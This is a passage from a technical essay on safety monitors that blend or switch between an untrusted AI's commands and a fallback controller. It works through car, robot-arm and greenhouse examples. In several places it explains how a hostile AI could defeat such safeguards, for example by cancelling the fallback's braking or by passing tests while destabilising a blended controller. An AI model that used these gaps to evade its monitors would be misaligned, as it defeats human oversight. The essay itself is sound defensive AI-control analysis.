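The function h from the car example can serve again. It is a control barrier function if, in every state where h is zero or more, at least one available action satisfies this condition:

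dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left-hand side is the rate at which the margin changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = γ·h, where γ is a positive constant. The margin may then shrink, but the maximum allowed rate falls as the margin gets smaller and reaches zero at the edge. A machine that starts with h at zero or more and always satisfies the condition never leaves the safe set.

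At each moment, the monitor considers the actions that satisfy the condition and that the machine can carry out, and finds the action u that minimises the squared distance to the AI's proposal, ‖u − u_AI‖². If the proposal already satisfies the condition, it passes through unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues call such a system an *active set invariance filter* because it keeps the machine inside a set of safe states.

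For the car, with acceleration u, the margin changes at the rate:

dh/dt = −v − (v/6)·u

Putting this into the condition and solving for u gives:

u ≤ −6 + 6γh/v

Suppose γ is 2 per second. At 40 metres, h is 6.67 metres and v is 20 m/s, so the limit is −6 + 4 = −2 m/s². The AI proposes +1 and the fallback −6, so the responses are:

- A hard switch applies −6 m/s².
- The smallest correction applies −2 m/s².
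- A blend applies λ·1 + (1 − λ)·(−6) = −6 + 7λ, which is at most −2 only if λ is no more than 4/7, or about 0.57.

The correction therefore brakes a third as hard as the switch. A constant −2 m/s² would not stop the car within 40 metres, but the limit becomes stricter as the margin shrinks. If the AI continues to propose +1 and the monitor always applies the smallest correction, the car slows down as follows:

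| Time | Distance left | Speed | Highest permitted acceleration | Largest safe λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40.0 m | 20.0 m/s | −2.0 m/s² | 0.57 |
| 0.5 s | 30.4 m | 18.3 m/s | −4.4 m/s² | 0.23 |
| 1 s | 21.8 m | 15.8 m/s | −5.3 m/s² | 0.10 |
| 2 s | 8.8 m | 10.2 m/s | −5.9 m/s² | 0.02 |

The correction starts gently, but within two seconds it is almost full braking. The car slows to a crawl less than a centimetre from the obstacle, so a real design would need extra margin for delays and errors. The benefit over a hard switch is larger if the AI soon corrects its output. For example, if it starts braking hard enough after half a second, the monitor stops intervening, and the passengers never feel the full force of the brakes.

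The limit of −2 m/s² comes from the choice of γ, since at 40 metres the car could physically still accelerate for a moment and stop in time. With γ at 1 per second, the limit at 40 metres would be −4 m/s², and the monitor would start to reduce the AI's acceleration at 57 metres instead of 45. A hard switch with a perfect model and no delay could wait until 33.3 metres, so the smallest correction begins earlier than a switch, though it is milder.

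Hobbs and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated both methods on a vehicle approaching a wall. The filters kept slightly further from the edge than the switching systems because of the α term, and they changed the command more smoothly.

### Why the permitted actions form a half-space

The optimisation is easy to solve for a large class of machines called *control-affine* systems. Their motion follows the equation:

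dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

Here x is the state and u is the action, which may consist of several numbers. Both f and g can be complicated, but the action is simply multiplied by g(x), so in any given state, doubling the action doubles its effect on the motion.

The rate at which h changes is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers in u, so the safety condition takes the form a·u ≥ b, where a and b depend on the state but not on the action. If u is a single number, as in the car, the permitted actions are all the numbers on one side of a limit. If u has two numbers, the permitted actions fill one side of a straight line. With three or more, they fill one side of a flat surface, a region called a *half-space*.

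The closest permitted action to a forbidden one lies straight across the boundary, at a right angle to it. If the machine's own limits don't get in the way, a formula gives the answer directly:

u = u_AI + a·(b − a·u_AI)/‖a‖²

For the car at 40 metres, a is −3.33 and b is 6.67. The AI's proposal of +1 gives a·u_AI = −3.33, which is 10 short of b. Dividing 10 by a² (11.1) and multiplying by a gives a correction of −3, so the result is 1 − 3 = −2 m/s², as before.

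The smallest correction differs from a blend once the car can also steer. Suppose that steering away from the obstacle helps as much as braking, and that the condition at some moment is:

forward acceleration − sideways acceleration ≤ −2

The AI proposes accelerating forwards at 1 m/s², and the fallback proposes braking at 6 m/s². Neither steers, so no blend can steer either, and the mildest safe blend brakes at 2 m/s². The smallest correction brakes at 0.5 m/s² and accelerates sideways at 1.5 m/s². It changes the AI's command by 2.1 m/s² in total, compared with 3 m/s² for the blend.

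The same geometry helps a drone flying alongside a wall. A correction can remove only the part of the command that would take the drone into the wall and leave its motion along the wall almost unchanged. Singletary and colleagues acknowledge that this is an advantage over their own racing-drone method.

The smallest correction depends on how engineers compare different kinds of command. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) presents a filter that can change an aircraft's acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. These have different units, so the designers must decide what change in roll rate is equivalent to a given change in acceleration, and their choice can affect the resulting manoeuvre.

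Several safety conditions can apply at once. Each one defines a half-space of actions, and the permitted actions are those in all of them. This region is convex, so any average of two permitted actions is also permitted at that moment. This doesn't hold for every machine, because sometimes the only safe choices are to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and averaging the two could lead to a collision.

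### When no action is permitted

The optimisation has no solution if every action the machine can take violates the condition. This can happen when engineers choose a safety function without accounting for the machine's limits. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) warns that an arbitrary safety function may fail the barrier condition, especially when the available commands are bounded.

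An obvious safety function for the car would be its distance from the obstacle, d. But acceleration doesn't change the distance immediately. It changes the speed first, so the condition on d contains no u and the monitor cannot use it to choose an action. Molnar and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to turn the condition on d into a new safety function. With γ at 1 per second, the new function is d − v, so the speed in m/s may not exceed the distance in metres. Applying the barrier condition to this function gives:

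u ≤ d − 2v

At 40 metres and 20 m/s, the car is allowed to keep its speed but not accelerate. If the AI keeps proposing to accelerate and the monitor applies the smallest correction each time, the monitor can no longer find a permitted action after about half a second, when the car is 30.5 metres away and travelling at 18.3 m/s. After one second, the required braking has grown to 7.4 m/s², more than the 6 m/s² the brakes can deliver.

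Engineers could add the brakes' limit to the optimisation problem and relax the safety condition whenever the two conflict. The problem would then always have a solution, but Molnar and colleagues point out that this gives up the formal guarantee, as does capping the command at the limit. Their own filter does not formally account for input limits. They tuned it so that its commands stayed within reasonable bounds in simulation.

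Another response is to hand over to the fallback completely. One of Hobbs and colleagues' algorithms does this whenever the optimisation has no solution, and they recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases. Handing over works in the car example, because at 18.3 m/s the car needs 27.8 metres to stop and has 30.5. But the condition v ≤ d doesn't ensure that the fallback can stop the car in time. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres from the obstacle, meets the condition but is certain to hit it.

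It is more reliable to base the safety function on the fallback from the start. The function h = d − v²/12 does this, since it measures the distance left after full braking. If the fallback brakes at 6 m/s², h stays constant, so the fallback's action always satisfies the condition. Every recoverable state therefore has at least one permitted action.

For more complicated machines, a *backup control barrier function* applies the same idea by simulation. At each step, the monitor simulates the fallback over a fixed period. It then looks for the action closest to the AI's proposal that keeps the simulated path safe and still lets the machine reach a small set of states that engineers know to be safe, such as hovering for a drone.

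The fallback can consist of two controllers. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows that one can bring the machine to the small safe region while the other keeps it there, as long as the second has full control inside the region. The handover should be gradual, because the method relies on derivatives and an instantaneous switch makes the motion non-smooth.

### A compromise between blending and correcting

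These guarantees require a lot of computation. The monitor has to calculate how a small change in the present action would shift the whole simulated path. For a machine whose state consists of n numbers, the monitor must solve n + n² differential equations at every step. The racing drone's state has 13 numbers, so its monitor would have to solve 182 equations instead of the 13 that a regulation function needs. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) adds that certification rules may exclude methods that solve a large optimisation problem during operation.

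They propose a compromise in which the monitor blends the two commands using the largest λ that satisfies the barrier conditions. The only unknown is λ, and a formula gives its value without a numerical solver. A solution always exists from a recoverable state, because λ = 0 gives the fallback's own command. In the car example, the result is λ = 4/7 and an acceleration of −2 m/s², the same as the smallest correction. In the example with steering, the method would still brake at 2 m/s², because no blend of the two commands can steer.

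van Wijk and colleagues also found a weakness in regulation functions. They simulated a vehicle with one controller that always accelerated towards a boundary and a fallback that always accelerated away from it. Under a regulation function, the vehicle stayed safe but oscillated near the boundary. The AI pushed it closer, the weight shifted to the fallback, the fallback pushed it back, and the weight returned to the AI. Neither the smallest correction nor their own method caused such oscillations.

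Singletary and colleagues had reported the opposite in their racing-drone paper. In a simulated pendulum with settings that let it approach the edge quickly, the smallest correction oscillated and the regulation function did not. They attribute this to numerical instability in the optimisation. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the machines, fallbacks and settings differed. For example, the oscillation that van Wijk and colleagues describe would not occur in a car whose fallback can only brake, because brakes cannot push a car backwards.

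## Mixing a person's commands with a machine's

Blending has its longest history in shared autonomy, or shared control, in which a person and a machine control the same robot. Dragan and Srinivasa trace the idea to 1963, when the engineer Goertz proposed manipulators for radioactive material that could turn a crank even if the operator's movements were imprecise. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides the problem into estimating what the person intends, planning a movement and blending the commands, and notes that the blending often begins with a simple weighted average.

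### Predicting the goal and setting the weight

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, show that their formula, (1 − α)U + αP, covers many earlier kinds of assistance. U is the person's command and P is the robot's. The robot predicts which object the person wants and plans a movement towards it. The weight α depends on how confident the robot is in its prediction.

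The simplest method predicts that the person wants the object nearest to the robot's hand. A better method also uses the path the hand has taken so far. For each object, it compares the best path from the start with the path already taken plus the best way to finish from there. If the second is a long detour, that object is probably not the goal.

Suppose the hand starts 30 cm from a cup and 50 cm from a bottle, and the person moves it 20 cm straight towards the bottle. It is now 25 cm from the cup and 30 cm from the bottle, so the nearest-object rule predicts the cup. But reaching the cup this way takes 45 cm instead of 30, while the route to the bottle involves no detour. In its simplest form, the rule is:

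P(goal | path) ∝ P(goal) · exp(−extra cost)

If the method penalises each object by its detour in tens of centimetres, and both objects were equally likely at the start, the bottle now has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82 percent. In tests on recorded movements, this method identified the right object for much more of each movement than the nearest-object rule did. It did worse when the objects lay in a line, because a small deviation from the line made it favour the farther one.

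Dragan and Srinivasa measured confidence as 1 − d/D, where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. They compared two ways of turning confidence into a weight, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, describe as follows:

- In the *aggressive* mode, the robot takes over completely (α = 1) once confidence reaches 0.4.
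- In the *timid* mode, α rises from 0 to 0.6 as confidence rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and then stays at 0.6.

If D is 50 cm, the aggressive robot takes control at 30 cm from the object. At 20 cm, the timid robot's command has a weight of 0.3. The aggressive mode is a hard switch, and *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) classifies it as one. Comparing the two modes therefore compares switching with blending, although here control passes from the person to the machine.

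Dragan and Srinivasa also prove that a blend can hold the robot still whatever the person commands in only two cases. In the first, the robot takes full control and refuses to move. In the second, the robot always commands the exact opposite direction, and its command is weighted so that the two cancel. If the robot's command is k times as large as the person's, that weight is 1/(k + 1). They set the second case aside as adversarial, but it is the same attack that cancelled the braking in the car example.

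### When strong help was better than weak help

In Dragan and Srinivasa's study, eight students used arm movements, tracked by a camera system, to make a robot grasp one of two objects. Some objects were easy to reach and others were at the limit of what the interface allowed. The experimenters also controlled whether the robot's prediction of the goal was right. They always asked the students to grasp the farther object. In half of the tasks, they gave the robot the goal, and in the other half it predicted the nearer object until the student's movements showed otherwise.

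| | Robot predicts the right object | Robot predicts the wrong object |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | About equally fast, opinions split | Timid mode faster |
| Hard task | Aggressive mode faster for every participant | Timid mode faster |

The average task took about 28 seconds. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds, and the aggressive mode took 19.4 seconds longer overall than the timid one. The 19.4 seconds overstates the case against switching, because the robot was wrong in half of the tasks by design. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive mode would be faster overall if the robot were wrong less than 16 percent of the time, which means that a mistaken takeover lost about five times as much time as a correct one saved. The 16 percent is a rough estimate because the study had only eight participants, and it would differ for other tasks.

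People mostly preferred whichever mode was faster. But on easy tasks where the robot was right, some chose the timid mode even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others did not notice that the aggressive robot had taken over, because it moved as they had intended.

When the aggressive robot headed for the wrong object, people quickly pushed the other way, which lowered the robot's confidence and gave them back control. In effect, the person also served as the monitor. But *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) warns that people can lose authority to a confident robot and end up fighting its assistance. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) calls choosing the weight the hard part of blending, since it depends on the task, the robot's uncertainty, and the person's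 skill and preferences.

### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot that waits until it is confident gives no help early on, which may be when the person needs it most. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, developed an alternative in which the robot does not have to settle on one goal. It keeps a probability for each goal and chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost:

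Q(a) = Σ P(g) · Q_g(a)

Q_g(a) is the cost of taking action a now and then moving optimally towards goal g. The formula treats the goal as if it will become known right after the current step. This makes the calculation fast enough for live control, but it also means the robot never acts just to find out what the person wants.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm ahead of the hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the person is equally likely to want either. The robot tries to minimize the average remaining distance. Moving 10 cm straight ahead leaves 31.6 cm to either cup, while moving 10 cm directly towards one cup leaves an average of 32.0 cm, so the robot moves straight ahead. A blending robot that was not yet confident about either cup would leave this movement to the person.

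*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (2023) describes blending as parallel and the alternative, which it calls policy shaping, as series. In blending, the person's and the machine's commands reach the robot side by side. In policy shaping, the person's command goes into the machine's calculation, and only the result reaches the robot.

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics. Each participant used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each method. Hindsight optimisation was faster and needed less joystick movement, and both differences were statistically significant. Yet participants tended to prefer blending and felt more in control with it. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), though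 with ten participants this was not significant. One participant recognised that hindsight optimisation was quicker but disliked the feeling that the robot had a mind of its own.

The people who liked hindsight optimisation adapted by letting the robot do most of the moving and only nudging it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, apparently because its strategy differed from theirs.

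The same group later gave 23 people a harder task, lining up a fork above a piece of food with a joystick that controlled only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. Hindsight optimisation was again faster than blending, and it also had a higher success rate. This time people ranked it above blending, although they still felt less in control. Blending was not significantly faster or more successful than no assistance. For 69 percent of the time, the robot's prediction of the goal was too uncertain for it to help, and the hardest step, turning the fork to face down, came at the beginning.

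### An automated search for failures

A few dozen people can try only a few arrangements of objects, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a search algorithm to look for situations in which shared autonomy fails. The algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the possible situations into a grid. One cell might cover situations with objects far apart and very noisy commands. In each cell, the algorithm keeps the situation in which the robot took longest. It then makes small changes to these situations, which can fill empty cells or produce slower results in filled ones.

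To compare blending with hindsight optimisation, they simulated a robot arm reaching for a single object with an obstacle in the way. Three features defined the grid: the sideways distance between the object and the obstacle, the noise in the simulated person's commands, and whether the robot's hand hit the obstacle. They ran one search of 20,000 situations for each method, filling 69 percent of the cells for blending and 47 percent for hindsight optimisation.

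These percentages, known as *coverage*, are the share of cells that the search filled with at least one situation. They are not failure rates, because a situation counts however rare it would be in practice, and many filled cells represent successful movements.

Half of the cells were reserved for collisions, so a method that never collided could fill at most 50 percent of the grid. Hindsight optimisation came close to that maximum with hardly any collisions, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis attribute to delays in the simulator. Blending filled 69 percent of the grid, so it must have filled at least 38 percent of the collision cells. Blending therefore led to collisions under a wide range of conditions, but the search doesn't show how often real users would meet those conditions.

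Some of these collisions happened even though the simulated person steered almost perfectly. The person was going round one side of the obstacle and the robot round the other, so the blend of their commands ran into it, as *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* had predicted. There was only one possible goal, so the robot was always fully confident, and the aggressive mode would have been identical to hindsight optimisation. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore tested the timid mode, with a constant weight of 0.6 on the robot's command. Their experiment compares this 60:40 blend with complete control by a robot that could plan around the obstacle.

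Blending was also slower, averaging 7.95 seconds compared with 6.70 for hindsight optimisation in the collision-free situations that the search kept. One reason was that opposing commands partly cancelled each other.

Hindsight optimisation had a different weakness, which appeared in searches with two bottles on a table. If the person wanted a bottle that stood close behind the other, the robot could stop at the front one, even when the person's commands were nearly perfect. As the robot's hand approached the front bottle, the software gave a very high probability to that bottle being the goal. This software added the robot's command to the person's, and the two cancelled out. A real person could have freed the robot by pushing the joystick all the way. Fontaine and Nikolaidis reproduced some of the failures with a real arm and joystick.

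### Sharing a steering wheel

Research on driving compares mixing with complete handover more directly. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, use a distinction from 1978 in which a person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they take turns. They cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from an automated car, but found only a few studies that compared sharing with trading.

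In a car, sharing usually means *haptic* shared control. A motor applies a limited force to the steering wheel, which the driver can feel and either follow or resist. The wheel's position depends on both the motor's force and the driver's, so the mixing happens in the wheel, not in software.

Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, tested both arrangements in a moving simulator and analysed the results of 30 drivers. The car drove itself at 100 km/h while they played Angry Birds on a screen beside them. A stationary vehicle then appeared ahead, and the car signalled the driver to take over, usually with five or seven seconds to spare. The driver either received full control at once or was still guided by the steering wheel through the lane change. Each driver faced ten takeovers per condition.

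With continued guidance, the drivers steered more consistently, turned less sharply and moved out of the path of a collision earlier, but they passed closer to the stationary vehicle. Van Dintel suggests this was probably because the guidance was always based on a four-second lane change. With five seconds' warning, drivers took about two seconds to react, which left only three before they reached the obstacle. In those situations, the drivers and the guidance also pushed against each other more strongly.

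Drivers had four collisions after a complete handover and one with shared control, out of about 300 takeovers each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A timing error also affected the comparison, because 45 of the 150 complete handovers meant to give seven seconds' warning gave only five. Van Dintel analysed them as five-second cases. The drivers rated the two systems about equally useful and satisfying.

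Shared control did much better in an earlier test by Flemisch and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues describe. The automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to the automation went off the road. Abbink argues from such results that drivers should share control for as long as they are responsible for catching the automation's mistakes, because sharing control keeps their hands on the wheel and lets them feel what the system is doing.

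De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a curve is very unlikely, and that sharing control brings little benefit in ordinary driving. In one study on a narrow road, drivers averaged 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with shared control and 8.7 cm with manual steering. They also drove faster with shared control, at 113 km/h instead of 106. Both sides eventually agree that trading control works better in simple environments and sharing it works better in moderately complex ones.

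Abbink argues for sharing control but makes an exception for emergency braking. He accepts that a car should brake by itself at the last moment, because the driver can no longer react in time and nobody relies on the system for normal driving. Emergency braking is much closer to the braking program in the car example than lane-keeping assistance is.

Giving a machine the authority to override a person can also be dangerous. De Winter and colleagues cite an emergency-steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues that included hostile automation, which steered the car into oncoming traffic. Stronger automation was better at preventing drivers' harmful steering movements, but it could be too strong for drivers to override when it was at fault.

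### Correcting a robot that works alone

In older systems, the person usually controls the robot and the machine helps. Some recent systems reverse these roles, which makes them more relevant to an untrusted AI. In Zhou and colleagues' *SAPS*, for example, the person steps in only when the neural network is heading for failure, and guides the robot's arm to a position from which the network can continue.

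*BlenDAgger* uses such interventions to train the network. HG-DAgger, an earlier method, gives the person full control during an intervention. *BlenDAgger* instead carries out a blend of the two commands and trains the network on the result. If the network's weight falls to zero during interventions, the two methods are the same.

Blending can keep some of the network's skill while the person corrects a small mistake, but it can also keep part of the mistake. Suppose the network moves the hand left at 10 cm/s, the person commands 10 cm/s to the right, and the network has a weight of 0.3. The hand moves right at only 4 cm/s, and the network learns from that speed instead of the one the person commanded.

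### Why a person is not like a braking program

Blending helps in these studies largely because the person and the machine have different information. *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* gives the example of a person who knows that the robot should take more care near a glass of water than near a box of tissues. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* describes an automated car that will not overtake because its sensors cannot see past a lorry. With shared control, the driver judges whether the road is clear while the system supports the manoeuvre. A program that only brakes has no comparable information about where the car should go.

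The person usually has the final say about the goal as well, so a machine that resists the person is failing at its job. A fallback, however, is supposed to resist the AI when a monitor flags the AI's action. People also push harder when they notice that the robot isn't following them. If blending weakens the command of a fallback that is already braking as hard as it can, the fallback can't compensate by braking harder.

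Apart from the hostile automation in the steering test, neither party in these experiments was trying to deceive the other. Hindsight optimisation infers what a person wants from their commands, and even honest but noisy commands sometimes sent Fontaine and Nikolaidis's simulated robot to the wrong bottle. A hostile controller could choose its commands to cause that error.

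## When two safe controllers combine into an unsafe one

In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's simulations, a robot arm hit an obstacle because the person was steering round one side of it and the robot round the other. Either route would have been safe on its own. Whether a blend of two safe commands is also safe depends on the shape of the set of safe actions.

A set is *convex* if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members. If actions a and b belong to a convex set, then λa + (1 − λ)b belongs to it too, for every λ from 0 to 1. A solid disc is convex, but a ring is not, because the line between two opposite points on it crosses the hole.

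If the safe actions form a convex set and both controllers propose safe actions, every blend of the two is safe for that step. The half-space constraints of a control barrier function always give a convex set. The guarantee covers only one step, because the blend takes the machine to a state that neither controller would have reached alone. Both conditions must hold again at the next step.

Convexity also helps when the AI's proposal is unsafe, as it is after a correct alarm. If the fallback's action is safe and some weight on the AI is safe, every smaller weight is safe too. In the car at 40 metres, the limit was 4/7, and any smaller λ was safe. An engineer who is unsure of the limit can therefore reduce λ without making a safe command unsafe. This isn't guaranteed if the set of safe actions isn't convex.

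### Two ways round a post

A post with a radius of 0.5 m has its centre 5 m straight ahead of a robot. The AI steers 15° left and the fallback 15° right. If the robot is small enough to treat as a point, a straight path at an angle θ passes 5·sin θ metres from the post's centre. At 15° this is 1.29 m, so each controller clears the post by 0.79 m.

Counting left as positive, the blend steers at this angle:

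θ = λ·15° + (1 − λ)·(−15°) = 15°·(2λ − 1)

The robot hits the post if 5·sin|θ| is less than 0.5, which means |θ| is less than 5.74°. That happens for every λ between about 0.31 and 0.69, and an equal blend hits the post head-on. If the robot has a radius of 0.3 m, the unsafe range widens to between 0.19 and 0.81.

The safe angles lie on both sides of the post with a gap between them, so they don't form a convex set. With λ = 0.9, the robot passes on the left. If an engineer lowers λ to 0.5 out of caution, the robot hits the post.

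The robot can drive straight ahead under the blend and still clear the post if it switches to either controller alone while it is at least 1.93 m from the centre, since 1.93·sin 15° is 0.5.

A random mixture works here if the robot tosses a coin once and keeps to the result, because it then follows one of two safe routes. But if it tosses again every 10 cm, and the controllers keep proposing the same two directions, the left and right turns nearly cancel and the robot hits the post in about 99 percent of runs. In the car example, a single toss sent half of the cars into the obstacle because only one of the two programs was safe.

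Rapid switching can amount to blending. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, describes the general result that, for linear systems in continuous time, a machine with no limit on how often it switches can get arbitrarily close to any state that a blend could reach.

### Choosing a route instead of averaging

*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, by Pete Trautman, explains when averaging is appropriate. Trautman assigns probabilities to the paths the person might want and the paths the robot might take, then adds a term that favors agreement between the two. The robot follows the most probable combination.

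Suppose the person commands an angle z and the robot has a single plan, a bell curve centred on the angle f with variance σ². The agreement term is another bell curve, centred on z with variance γ. Their product peaks at:

θ = (σ²·z + γ·f) / (σ² + γ)

This is a blend with a weight of σ²/(σ² + γ) on the person's command, so the command gets more weight when the robot's plan is more uncertain. Ordinary blending is therefore the special case of Trautman's method in which each party has one plan. Trautman (2016) writes in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* that ordinary blending assumes the operator "will only do one thing in the future", and that the robot will too.

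Near the post, the robot has two plans. Suppose it gives the route on the right a probability of 60 percent and the route on the left 40 percent, and the person steers 15° to the left. Blending averages the person's command with the robot's favourite route and may hit the post. Trautman's method multiplies the probability of each route by its agreement with the person. If the agreement falls off with a spread of 10°, the scores are:

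- Right: 0.6·exp(−30²/(2·10²)) = 0.007
- Left: 0.4·exp(0) = 0.4

The robot goes left, which is its second choice but is safe and suits the person. No fixed weight does as well in such cases. Similar weights on the robot and the person cause a collision, a large weight on the robot overrides the person's safe choice, and a large weight on the person leaves them without help.

Trautman's general theorem is that blending is suboptimal in agreement, safety and efficiency whenever either party has more than one plan. The wording is too strong, because he concedes that blending is optimal if the two favourite plans are close together. "Suboptimal" means that another path has a higher probability under his model, which doesn't always make the blended path dangerous. The result therefore depends on how good the model is, and he ran no experiments to test it.

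The idea can still help with an untrusted AI. If engineers have verified both routes round the post, the AI's command can decide which one the robot takes. A hostile AI could then choose the slower route, but it could not steer the robot between the two routes and into the post.

### Stable alone, unstable together

Other failures appear only over many steps. A controller is *stabilising* if it brings a machine back to the desired state from any starting point. *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a fixed blend of two stabilising controllers can drive the machine further and further from that state.

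Take a greenhouse with two errors to correct, x in the temperature and y in the humidity, measured in suitable units. Controllers adjust a heater and a humidifier once per step. When the AI is in charge, the errors change as follows:

- next x = 0.5x + 4y
- next y = 0.5y

When the fallback is in charge, the roles are reversed:

- next x = 0.5x
- next y = 4x + 0.5y

Written as matrices, these rules are:

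F_AI = [[0.5, 4], [0, 0.5]]  F_fallback = [[0.5, 0], [4, 0.5]]

Under the AI, the humidity error halves at every step. The temperature error may grow at first because it picks up four times the humidity error, but once the humidity error is nearly gone, the temperature error dies out too. The fallback works the same way, with temperature and humidity swapped.

The *eigenvalues* of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches certain directions. If all of them are smaller than 1 in size, the errors eventually vanish. Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 0.5, so both controllers are stabilising.

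Blending the commands blends the matrices. With equal weights, the result is:

[[0.5, 2], [2, 0.5]]

Its eigenvalues are 2.5 and −1.5. If both errors start at 1, they are 2.5 after one step, 6.25 after two, and over 9,500 after ten. For other weights, the larger eigenvalue is 0.5 + 4·√(λ(1 − λ)), which is greater than 1 for every λ between about 0.016 and 0.984, so a 2 percent weight on either controller is enough to make the greenhouse unstable.

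The blend fails because it creates a feedback loop in which temperature and humidity errors disturb each other. Under the AI alone, humidity errors disturb the temperature but not the reverse, and under the fallback alone, temperature errors disturb the humidity but not the reverse.

Li and colleagues show that such pairs are easy to construct for linear machines with at least two state variables and as many independent controls. For almost any linear controller and any fixed λ strictly between 0 and 1, they can find a second controller that stabilises the machine on its own but makes the blend unstable. Their theorem excludes only first controllers that remove the whole error in a single step. It should also exclude controllers that multiply every error by the same factor, as a lemma in their proof does. For example, if the fallback halved every error, no stabilising linear partner could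 make the blend unstable.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and most pairs of controllers may blend without trouble. But the second controller is chosen with the first one and λ already known, and a hostile AI that has studied its safeguards would know both. Such an AI could pass every test while in sole control and still destabilise the machine once the monitor starts to blend the two controllers' outputs.

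Whether a blend is stable also depends on the number of state variables and controls. In a linear machine with two state variables and one control, a fixed blend of two stabilising linear controllers is always stable, because the controller settings that stabilise such a machine form a convex set. With more state variables or more controls, stability is not guaranteed. Even in the simple case, changing the blend's weight from step to step can cause instability.

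### Switching back and forth

The same greenhouse shows that a hard switch has a matching fault. If the AI and the fallback take turns, one step each, the combined effect of two steps is:

F_fallback · F_AI = [[0.25, 2], [2, 16.25]]

The larger eigenvalue is about 16.5, so the errors grow about 16.5-fold every two steps. That is faster than under the equal blend, which multiplies them by 6.25 in the same time. The table gives the larger of the two errors when both start at 1:

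| Steps | AI alone | AI for one step, then fallback | Equal blend | Alternating every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.25 | 18.25 | 6.25 | 18.25 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 13.56 | 39.1 | 301 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 9,537 | 1.35 million |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 91 million | 1.65 trillion |

A single permanent handover is stable because the fallback eventually removes any errors the AI left. It can still be unsafe. After the handover, the humidity error rises to 18.25 before it falls, so if the plants die at an error of 10, the fallback has taken over too late.

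Choosing between the two controllers by a fair coin toss at every step doesn't help either. Averaged over many runs, the errors still grow 2.5-fold per step, as they do with the equal blend. They vanish if a single toss at the start decides which controller to use for the whole run.

Shorten and colleagues report that, for linear systems controlled in steps, stability under every possible switching pattern is equivalent to stability under every possible blend, including blends whose weights change at each step. So if some blend of two controllers is unstable, some pattern of switching between them is unstable too. An engineer who replaces the blend with a switch therefore also has to limit how often it changes controllers.

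### Slowing down the switches

The classical remedy is a *dwell time*, a minimum period between switches. If every controller stabilises the system on its own, a long enough dwell time always keeps it stable as control switches between them. *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives Geromel and Colaneri's version of this theorem for machines controlled in steps, with conditions that a computer can check to find a sufficient dwell time.

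In the greenhouse, if each controller stays in charge for k steps at a time, a full cycle of 2k steps multiplies the errors by about:

(64k² + 2) / 4^k

For k = 1 this is 16.5. For k = 5 it is still 1.56, so the errors grow, but for k = 6 it is 0.56 and they shrink. Shorten and colleagues describe a general rule by Morse that also gives six steps for the greenhouse. Under this rule, each controller must stay in charge until the overall error can't be larger than when it took over, whatever the starting state. For most machines the rule gives a longer period than necessary, and finding the shortest safe dwell time is hard.

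A dwell time can delay a safeguard when it is needed. Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, warn that the active controller may perform unacceptably before the next switch is allowed, and that in a nonlinear machine the state may grow without limit in that time. If the car's monitor had to leave the AI in charge for 0.6 seconds, the car would travel 12 metres before the fallback could brake.

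The restriction can apply to the fallback alone, so that the monitor may interrupt the AI at any moment but the fallback must keep control for a minimum time. In the greenhouse, this works if the minimum is at least nine steps. With a minimum of eight, the errors still grow, though very slowly, if control repeatedly alternates between one step for the AI and eight for the fallback. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues followed a rule of this kind, which is one reason it became so slow.

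Other remedies allow more flexibility:

- *Average dwell time* permits a few quick switches if they are rare enough over a longer period.
- *Hysteresis* replaces the clock with a margin. In the version that Hespanha and colleagues use, each controller has a score that is low when its assumptions fit the machine's behaviour. The system switches only when the active controller's score exceeds the best score by a set percentage. Neural Simplex uses a similar margin before it returns control to the AI.
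- In a method by Branicky, which Shorten and colleagues describe, each controller has its own energy-like measure of the remaining error. A controller may take over again only if its measure is no higher than when it last gave up control.

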